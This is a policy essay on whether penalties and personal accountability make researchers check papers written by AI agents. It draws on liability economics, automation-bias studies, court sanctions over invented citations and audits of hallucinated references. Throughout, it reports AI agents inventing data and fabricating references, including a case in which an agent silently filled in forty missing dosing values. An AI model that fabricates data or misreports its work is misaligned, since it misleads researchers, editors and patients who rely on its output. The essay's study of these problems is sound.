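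In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this problem in employment. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative thinking and on speaking and writing skills, because the tests don't measure them. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more items of worse quality. When a worker's tasks compete for the same time and attention, the case for rewarding one of them gets weaker as the others get harder to measure. In some cases, the best contract is a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance.

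The strength of this argument against penalties for fake references depends on how much time checking references takes away from checking the data. An operator who spends five of ten hours opening references by hand has only five left for the patient records. If software checks the references in a minute, the operator has nearly all ten hours for the records, and the penalty does little harm. Since such software now exists, penalties for fake references seem worth keeping, provided that nobody treats genuine references as evidence that the data are sound.

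The piece-rate example is more worrying. A university that promotes people for the number of papers they publish rewards the output that an agent makes easiest to produce, while its promotion committee still can't easily see careful checking.

### The advantage of not knowing

Under the NIH rules, a careless operator commits misconduct only if they knew of the risk. Parameswaran describes a similar test for recklessness in American criminal law.

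Suppose that the sanction for misconduct is 2,000 hours, the chance of detection is 0.05, and an investigator can always prove what the operator knew. An operator who has learned that the agent invents data will check, because checking takes 10 hours and skipping the checks means an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 30 hours. An operator who never found out doesn't check and expects to lose nothing. Learning about the risk therefore leaves the operator 10 hours worse off, and raising the sanction won't give operators a reason to learn, because it applies only to those who already know.

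In practice, the advantage of not checking is smaller, because a retraction can follow whether or not the operator knew of the problem. But under the narrow reading of ORI's guidance, an operator could still benefit from having only a vague idea of how a particular agent handles data.

Operators have a better reason to learn about risks if they must pay for harm regardless of what they knew. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier work which found that strict liability (liability without fault) gives people the right incentive to inform themselves. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, and one analysis found that it could be too strong. These results assume that people have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that under either rule insurance can leave people better off uninformed,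 because it covers the uncertainty that learning would otherwise resolve. Researchers covered by a university's policy may therefore have less reason to find out how their agents fail.

*Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts* (Dong, 2025) compares penalties for harm, penalties for failing to comply with a rule, and a combination of the two. In Dong's model, the incentives deter everyone from knowingly breaking the law, so a lawmaker's real influence is over whether people inquire. For research agents, this would mean penalising operators who didn't open the log as well as those who opened it and ignored what was there.

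### Care per paper, and the number of papers

Negligence and strict liability can both lead operators to check each paper properly. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) makes this argument for accidents in general, assuming that courts catch everyone and that everyone can pay. Under strict liability, operators pay for all the harm they cause, so they choose the level of care that minimizes the total of checking costs and expected harm. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court requires. If the court requires that same level of care, meeting the standard is their cheapest option.

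When detection is imperfect, negligence gives operators a slightly stronger incentive to check than strict liability does, because a careful operator faces no penalty. In the first example, the condition becomes c < p0 × q × S, and at a detection rate of 0.05 the threshold falls from 800 hours to about 670. An operator whose largest possible loss is 700 hours would therefore check under negligence but not under strict liability.

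The rules differ more in how many papers they encourage. Suppose that a flawed paper does 200 hours of harm, and that a 10-hour check leaves a 5 per cent chance of a flaw. The expected harm is then 10 hours, so society loses 20 hours per paper, including the check. Under negligence, the operator bears only the 10 hours of checking, because an operator who has taken proper care is not liable for the flaws that get through.

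If each further paper is worth a little less to the operator, so that the 50th is worth 20 hours and the 100th only 10, the operator will produce 100 papers under negligence, all properly checked, but only 50 under strict liability. The second 50 take more hours from everyone together than they are worth to the operator. This overproduction mattered less when a paper took months to write, because the work itself limited how many anyone produced. With an agent doing the writing, checking may be the largest task left.

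Another advantage of strict liability is that nobody has to establish how carefully the operator checked. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which a court can't easily observe or include in a standard of care. How closely someone read an agent's log is just as hard to establish. American courts nevertheless tend to reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a restriction that Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers a mistake. Running a research agent is becoming too common to qualify. Retraction already works rather like strict liability, since an editor can retract an unreliable paper without finding anyone at fault, but the penalty for an author is much smaller than the harm the dosing paper could do.

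The argument for fewer papers has a serious weakness in science because it is based on a paper's benefit to the operator and its harm to others, but not its benefit to others. A correct dosing paper could help thousands of patients who will never pay the researcher. If operators had to pay for all the harm from their flawed papers but received only a small part of the benefit from their sound ones, strict liability could lead to too few papers. This objection is much weaker for papers that hardly anyone would miss.

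### When careful operators give up

Heavy penalties can also drive away operators who check. Suppose half of all flaws are detected, and each detected flaw brings a sanction of 10,000 hours, about five years of work. A careful operator whose papers still have a 0.05 chance of a flaw after checking expects to lose 0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 250 hours per paper, plus the 10 hours spent checking. Unless a paper is worth at least 260 hours to them, they will write it without the agent or not write it at all.

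Limiting the sanction to careless operators helps only if investigators can tell who was careless. Polinsky and Shavell explain that wrongly punishing careful people discourages them from a useful activity and weakens deterrence, because taking care then makes less difference to whether they are punished. People may also take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found careless. For example, a researcher who repeats every step of an agent's analysis by hand is unlikely to be punished but gains little from using the agent.

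Operators also have less reason to disclose that they used an agent if disclosure attracts scrutiny. Suppose that disclosure raises the chance of detection from 0.05 to 0.5, and the sanction is 800 hours. A careless operator then expects to lose 108 more hours by disclosing, and a careful one 18 more. Both have a reason to keep quiet, though the careless operator's is stronger, and editors need to know about the agent in either case.

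A similar problem arises when an author finds a flaw after publication. They expect to lose 0.05 × 800 = 40 hours if they say nothing, but 800 if they report it and receive the full sanction. Polinsky and Shavell propose setting the penalty for people who report themselves just below the expected loss from staying silent, here slightly under 40 hours. Deterrence hardly changes, because an operator deciding whether to check still expects to lose about 40 hours for each flawed paper. The hospital also learns sooner that the dose may be wrong. The Hong Kong professor who asked for a retraction over AI-generated references still gave up senior posts, which is unlikely to encourage other authors to come forward.

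## Do penalties and personal accountability make people check in practice?

Becker's model predicts that operators will check more when the expected penalty rises. Real operators may not know the penalty, and some may trust an agent so completely that checking never occurs to them. Psychologists began studying this kind of trust in the 1990s, often with pilots, and found that accountability reduces it only in some circumstances.

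### Experiments with automated aids

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the aid's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. The researcher in the dosing case made something like an error of omission, because the agent didn't flag the forty gaps and the researcher didn't look for any.

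In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether people rely less on an automated aid when they expect to justify their performance to somebody. They reported that participants who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to automation bias.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for in a simulated flying task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Accountability for a narrower part of the job, such as speed, didn't reduce errors in the same way.

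Many of a corresponding author's duties are administrative. If the students' results carry over to authors, those duties will do little to make anyone look at the data. ICMJE's requirement that authors answer for accuracy is closer to the kind of accountability that worked.

Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave false information. Telling some pilots they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

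The second finding is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be the kind of people who feel accountable. The first could be a result of a small sample, but pilots also already answer for their aircraft, so an experimenter's reminder may add very little. Another declaration form may likewise have little effect on a researcher who has signed dozens of papers.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing signs of trouble that they had expected but that never appeared. If researchers' memories are no better, an editor who asks them whether they checked the agent's data may get a sincere but wrong answer. A log of the files they opened would be better evidence.

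More recent experiments have tested people's trust in language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave written cases and advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The second group scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the first, so training in AI didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. The experiment didn't vary accountability, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught more errors if they had expected somebody to question them afterwards.

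All of these tasks were short, and people could usually find the evidence against the aid quickly. A pilot can glance at another instrument, but the dosing researcher would have to open the hospital's records and trace forty values, which might take a day. People who make quick checks because they are accountable could still skip one that takes that long.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have faced penalties for unchecked AI output since 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers suing an airline in New York used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as the author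 of an invented opinion.

The case was widely reported, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would deter other lawyers. Two years later, he called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). By then Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, had started to collect such cases. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material made up by an AI system, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases that July. In the latest count, from October 2026, the company Vaquill found 2,184 on the site, 1,492 of them from the United States.

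| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | – |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The database of cases could grow faster even if sanctions were making lawyers more careful. Its total can only go up, and the daily rate also depends on things such as how many lawyers use AI and what share of invented citations courts catch. Suppose that in one year 1,000 lawyers draft with AI, 5 per cent of them file an invented citation, and courts catch half of those. The database gains 25 cases. A few years later 10,000 lawyers use AI, 2 per cent file an invented citation, and courts catch 80 per cent. The database now gains 160 cases, even though each lawyer who uses AI is less than half as likely to file an invented citation as before.

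The number of recorded cases may well have risen partly because more lawyers use AI than in 2023 and more invented citations are caught. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for them, Charlotin has built a program that checks references, and people who read about his database can send in cases it would otherwise have missed. But Charlotin told NPR that there were probably "many, many, many more" cases than the database contained, so the problem could also be growing faster than the total suggests. To measure the effect of sanctions, researchers would need to know how many filings are written with AI and what share of them contain invented citations, including those that nobody noticed.

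Many of the people in the database also aren't lawyers. Three of its five earliest cases involve people who represented themselves, and they have no professional licence to lose. They are in a similar position to the independent operator with no academic job.

Three years of sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from citing fake cases. This is discouraging for journals, because courts should find fake citations easier to deter. The opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes and can usually look up every case within minutes. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and gain nothing by finding a fake reference.

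The penalties in court are often light, though. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI, but also granted part of the lawyer's motion. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would earn back the fine in a little over three hours. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility may be "in tatters" afterward, but that some still win because they were right about the law. Damage to a lawyer's reputation adds to the penalty, but nobody has measured by how much.

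The same judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse". That is a stricter standard than the federal rules on research misconduct, under which an operator who didn't know the risk may escape a finding. Some courts are also moving towards requiring checks in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a rule change in one American court system that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so a lawyer who pays for a professional tool still has to check its output.

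### Are there fewer invented references?

No court supervises the reference lists of scientific papers, but the references are easier to count. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each reference's title in large indexes of scholarly work and then in Google Scholar. Some real references never match because they contain misprints or cite obscure sources, so they took the failure rate before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This method lets them estimate how many fake references a collection contains without proving that any particular one is fake.

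| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Rates of hallucinated references rose most steeply from mid-2024 and were still rising when the data ended. If the trend continued through the end of 2025, the four collections gained about 147,000 such references that year.

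The Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues found a similar rise in biomedicine. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works, reports that 18 of the 30 references in one article were fake. Some of the fabricated references had already reached systematic reviews that doctors rely on.

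The two audits agree on the trend but differ widely on the level. Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in a single month. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two studies, and much of the gap probably comes from their methods. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues' Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and that it tested how often flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabricated references it missed. Its figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues included every reference that looked academic, and their estimate assumes that only AI has made references harder to match since 2022.

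Hallucinated references have also appeared in papers at computing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted only references confirmed by hand to be fake, and found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on teaching computer science, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

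These authors were already responsible for their references under the conferences' rules. The detection company GPTZero found hallucinated references in papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and points out that the conference's policy already made such references grounds for rejection. ACL's organisers had already rejected some submissions for hallucinated references during review before they found more than 100 accepted papers with the same fault. Those papers could be resubmitted in the normal way.

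Until recently hardly anyone enforced penalties, so none of this shows that they don't work. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who weren't trying to audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the published version. Experience would therefore have taught authors that fake references usually go unnoticed.

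### Who makes these mistakes

Zhao and colleagues found that inexperienced authors are overrepresented on papers with hallucinated references. On arXiv, last authors on these papers had published 62.1 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without hallucinated references. By 2025 this gap had closed, because the last authors on papers with hallucinated references had greatly increased their output. The deterrence model would predict that newcomers are overrepresented, since they have less reputation to lose. But newcomers also know the literature less well and are less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

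Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates than papers by large teams. Large teams have more people who might check a reference, but they may also have more experience or use AI differently.

Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors skipping a check than a few producing worthless papers in bulk. By contrast, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of 50 survey papers about AI, found 13 fabricated references in four of the papers and none in the other 46. Its sample is much smaller and covers one kind of paper, so Zhao and colleagues' result is the better guide to science in general. But the re-audit also shows how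 detection software can miss fabrications. An earlier version of the audit had extracted no references from 16 of the papers, including three of the four with fabrications.

### Before and after arXiv's ban

arXiv's one-year ban, announced in May 2026, ought to be a good test of deterrence. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, however, and the Lancet audit ends in February 2026. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of reference rates before and after the ban.

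A simple comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the people submitting have changed. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) reports that single-author papers made up 14.11 per cent of arXiv submissions in the second quarter of 2026, up from 10.50 per cent a year earlier. Since single authors have higher rates of hallucinated references, the overall rate could rise even if the ban made every kind of author more careful. In October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per month, which may reduce the share of single-author papers. The limit counts only against the person who submits the paper, so teams, unlike single authors, can divide their submissions among their members.

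AI tools have also improved. The search tools that Tay tested almost never invent references, so the rate of invented references could fall even if nobody checks more. A better study would apply Zhao and colleagues' method to arXiv and to a preprint server without such a ban, and compare how their rates changed after May 2026. Better tools should affect both servers, at least within the same field, while fear of arXiv's ban should mainly affect arXiv.

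Even that study would need data on whether authors had heard of the ban and how likely they thought arXiv was to catch them.

### Rules that ask authors to own up

Disclosing AI use is much less work than checking, since it takes only a sentence or a box on a form. Since 2023 the JAMA Network's medical journals have asked every author whether they used AI to create or edit a manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in about 3.3 per cent of the more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 of these journals between August 2023 and October 2025. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 5.7 per cent among 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals.

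Actual use is almost certainly much higher. AlFayyad and colleagues cite earlier studies that put it between 28 and 76 per cent, so even the lowest estimate is about five times the BMJ figure. Liang et al. (2025) used word patterns to estimate how much of a large body of papers a language model had modified. By September 2024 the figure was up to 22 per cent in computer science and up to 9 per cent in mathematics and the Nature journals. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the earlier studies count people who use AI for anything, while Liang et al. measure traces in the text, and light editing may leave none. They don't give a precise rate of concealment, but all of them are well above what authors declare.

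A study of published papers found even less disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found 76 papers disclosing the use of AI writing tools among about 75,000 published since 2023, although 70 per cent of the journals had clear rules on this. Only one in 40 of the papers suspected of using AI disclosed it. But the overall disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

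The study suggests that authors fear the stigma. Some may also have used AI only to correct their English and thought that not worth mentioning. Either way, they had little reason to expect trouble for saying nothing, and disclosing might well have caused them some. The figures therefore fairly measure what a rule achieves when hardly anyone checks compliance. They also suggest that an editor who relies on authors to disclose that an agent did the analysis will miss most such papers.

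NeurIPS (2026) went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write most of the paper. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed this rule, and the organisers warned that they might reject the work of anyone who broke it. The organisers then ran the submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote each passage. It flagged every passage as AI-written in 28.2 per cent of papers.

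The organisers didn't treat that result as proof. They repeated the test with shorter passages, which made it harder for a paper to get a high score, and considered other evidence such as the authors' declarations. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, including 22 whose authors had denied using AI or left the question blank. Another 123 faced rejection unless their authors could prove that they had complied. Nearly a third of the submissions were therefore rejected or at risk of rejection under a rule whose penalty the authors could have read beforehand.

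The rule may still have had some effect. The share of papers in this track in which Pangram flagged every passage more than tripled from 8.2 per cent in 2025. In a NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, which didn't have this rule, the share rose about fivefold, but only from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent. The share therefore grew by a smaller factor under the rule but by more percentage points, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the rule helped. Position papers are also unusually easy for an AI system to write, which makes the two tracks harder to compare. Even so, a great many authors were willing to take the risk despite a signed declaration and a general threat, perhaps because few expected the organisers to look.

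The rule also tested who wrote the text, so obeying or breaking it did not show whether an author had checked the data.

### What a retraction costs an author

An operator's decision also depends on how much a retraction hurts. Economists have mostly measured the harm through citations to the author's other work, on the theory that readers who lose trust in one paper will lose some trust in the rest.

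*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who hadn't. Citations to the first group's earlier papers fell by about 10 per cent on average. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of this difference after honest mistakes.

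Within a team, junior members seem to lose more from a retraction. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that a retraction did little damage to the earlier work of eminent co-authors, while less eminent co-authors lost a substantial number of citations, especially if they had worked with an eminent co-author. The two findings are compatible. A famous scientist whose own fraud comes to light has a lot of reputation to lose, but when several people sign a bad paper, readers may assume that the famous one wasn't to blame.

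*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2025) found that authors who had a paper retracted often stopped publishing around the time of the retraction, particularly if they had little experience or the retraction attracted a lot of attention. Some of them may have been about to leave anyway. Those who stayed kept and formed more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction, so a retraction doesn't necessarily isolate an author.

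With agents' papers, this pattern can put the penalty on the wrong person, because readers can't see who ran the agent and guess from reputation. If a junior researcher ran the agent in the dosing case and an eminent colleague only signed, most of the penalty would fall on the junior researcher, who could have checked the paper. But if a professor ran the agent and added a student's name, the student could lose more than the professor.

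Lu, Jin and colleagues (*The Retraction Penalty*, 2013) found that citations to an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent per year after a retraction, but did not fall when the authors had reported the error themselves. Readers apparently show these authors some of the leniency that Polinsky and Shavell recommend for people who come forward.

Almost all of these retractions happened before anyone could have an agent write a paper, and people may judge faults involving AI more harshly. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, argued on X that a hallucinated reference should earn something like a speeding ticket and not end a career. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* reports that other users called Miller dishonest and a "pathetic loser". These replies are poor evidence of what a hiring committee would do, but they suggest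 that some academics would informally punish an author for a fault that a journal might handle with a correction.

These studies measure the penalty for being caught, but none tests whether it makes authors check more. A 10 per cent fall in citations hurts a scientist who wants promotion or grants. But it is a much weaker deterrent if journals act on only a small fraction of flawed papers, and it does not deter an operator who has no earlier papers to cite.

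### Oversight of a whole study

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how many errors operators find in an agent's study when they are held accountable for it and when they aren't. The evidence about references is a weak substitute. Zhao and colleagues describe checking citations as one of the easiest problems of its kind, because a reference either exists or doesn't and the indexes needed to check it are already available. They add that real papers cited for claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect. Invented measurements like those in the dosing paper are even harder to detect.

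The experiments with pilots and students are closer in one respect, because they measured whether people looked at the evidence behind an aid's advice. If their results apply to research agents, making operators answer for accuracy should help some of them, but reminding experienced researchers of a duty they already have may do very little. It is much less clear whether either measure would lead someone to spend ten hours checking a paper that already looks finished.

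A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give operators an agent's paper with its data, code and logs, and include faults that take different amounts of work to find, such as a fake reference, a number that doesn't match the code and a set of filled-in gaps. Most of the faults could come from papers that failed Lee and colleagues' audit. The researchers would tell half of the operators at the start that a statistician would question them about the analysis. They would also record which files everyone opened, because people can misremember what they checked.

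## Would the rules stop responsibility from being spread too thin?

An operator who works alone knows that nobody else will check the paper. The dosing paper had two authors, a journal with reviewers, a university and a developer, and each could assume that somebody else would look at the data. Involving so many parties can cause at least three problems, and a rule that solves one can make another worse.

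### Many hands, a gap and a crumple zone

The problem of many hands, which goes back to Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses an excuse that people in organisations often make: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The colleague who signed the dosing paper could say this, because the researcher would probably have submitted it without a co-author. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He also rejects a plea of ignorance from anyone who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake.

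In 2004 Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes there is nobody to hold responsible. Normally a manufacturer tells the operator what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over the machine and therefore responsibility for it. This doesn't work when the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

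*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can land on a person who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The controls also gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems.

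The dosing researcher isn't in a crumple zone, because they had the hospital's records and could have counted the missing values in minutes. Although the colleague could have refused to sign, they are closer to being in one, at least under arXiv's rule, which would suspend them for the output of an agent they never used.

### Somebody chose to run the agent

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that losing control of a machine creates a responsibility gap. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure, but knew one might happen and chose to drive. Likewise, people who deploy an autonomous system are responsible if they knew, or should have known, what kinds of accident it could cause, even if they didn't predict when or how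 one would happen. An article on AIhub adds that "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible, although people chose the system's objectives and permissions.

This reply works well for the dosing paper. The researcher chose to use an agent, and several audits had found that agents misreport their data. The researcher also had time to check the agent's work, which nobody had with the lift, because a lift's decision takes effect at once and a paper has no effect until somebody submits it. Although the researcher couldn't have predicted the forty values, they could have found them before submitting the paper.

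The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. For example, an agent might distort a dataset in a way that no audit has reported, and a careful operator might miss it. Somebody still chose to run the agent, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. Such cases may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as developers fix the obvious faults.

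Showing that somebody made a choice also doesn't show whose choice matters most. The developer chose to sell the agent, the university may have chosen to buy it, and the researcher chose to submit the paper. The reply therefore closes the gap largely by bringing back the problem of many hands.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener accepts this and calls the result an "abundance" of responsibility. Kiener holds that a person must answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they weren't at fault. A lorry driver who takes every care and still hits a child doesn't deserve blame, but owes the parents an explanation. By this standard, the researcher and the developer's engineers would both have to answer for an agent's error, even an unforeseeable one.

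With so many people answerable, it is impractical to question all of them and unfair to single out a few. Kiener suggests that somebody can resolve this by volunteering to answer. That person was already answerable, so nobody wrongs them by accepting the offer. This is a good argument for having a guarantor, but it only justifies asking the guarantor for an explanation, not punishing them for an error they had no means of finding.

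### The volunteer's dilemma

Even if every author is fully responsible, each may leave the checking to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this kind of situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) give the example of a broken traffic light on a busy road. Every driver wants it reported but would rather someone else phoned.

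Suppose a paper has n authors and only one of them needs to check it. Whoever checks loses c, and every author gains v, which is larger than c. A sole author will check, because they gain v − c overall. If there are several authors, each has to guess what the others will do.

The model has one equilibrium in which all the authors behave alike. Each skips the check with the same probability, x, and none could do better by changing their own behaviour. An author who checks gets v − c. An author who skips the check gets v unless the other n − 1 authors all skip it too, so they can expect v × (1 − x^(n−1)). Authors are only willing to leave the matter to chance if these two amounts are equal, which means that

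x^(n−1) = c/v

The chance that nobody checks is x^n, or

(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose a check takes 10 hours and reduces each author's expected penalty by 50 hours, so c/v is 0.2. With the earlier numbers for a single operator and a detection rate of 0.05, a reduction that large requires a sanction of 4,000 hours for each author, five times the sanction needed to get a sole author to check.

| Authors | Chance that a given author checks | Chance that nobody checks |
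|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

In the model, authors decide separately, all have the same amount to gain and lose, and care about nothing else. None of this is quite true of co-authors. The colleague would need longer to check the dosing paper than the researcher, who already has the records. Co-authors can also talk to each other. The model has other equilibria, in which one particular author checks and the rest don't, and a short email could be enough to settle who that is.

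Experiments support only part of the theory. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts a rise.

One explanation, from Bergstrom and colleagues, is that some people like to be the one who helps. They put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member would receive most of a bonus too. Between 15 and 36 per cent of people volunteered at the first possible moment, although waiting might have let somebody else pay. The share was lowest when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and highest when it cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid.

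A large team will probably include somebody like this, but a small one may not. If 15 per cent of researchers were eager checkers, a team of 20 would have a 4 per cent chance of having none, and a team of two a 72 per cent chance. The real share may be lower, because ten hours of checking costs far more than $4. Agents make small teams more likely by doing work that would otherwise need more co-authors.

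### What bystanders do

John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. The other voices were recordings, so each participant was the only person listening. Of those who believed they were alone with the victim, 85 per cent reported the emergency before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person could hear, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others could.

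These figures are each bystander's chance of helping, not the victim's chance of getting help. If the other bystanders had been real and had acted independently at the same rates, the chance that nobody helped would have been about 15 per cent with one bystander, 14 per cent with two and 16 per cent with five. Extra bystanders would have made almost no difference to the victim. Similarly, extra authors may add very little checking, though readers may trust a paper more because several people signed it.

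The comparison is loose. The study had only 13 students in two of the conditions and 26 in the other, and they had minutes to react, whereas authors have weeks. The students also hadn't agreed to look after anyone, but authors agree to answer for a paper when they sign it. That agreement should make authors less likely to leave the work to others, if they take it seriously.

### Delegating to a machine

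An operator can also share responsibility with the agent, at least in their own mind. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants rolled a die ten times and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

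| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who wrote out the rules had to specify each lie, while those who turned the dial towards profit could leave the details to the machine. An operator who asks an agent for "a publishable result" can leave the details to it in much the same way. If the agent invents data, the operator can say, perhaps sincerely, that they never asked for that.

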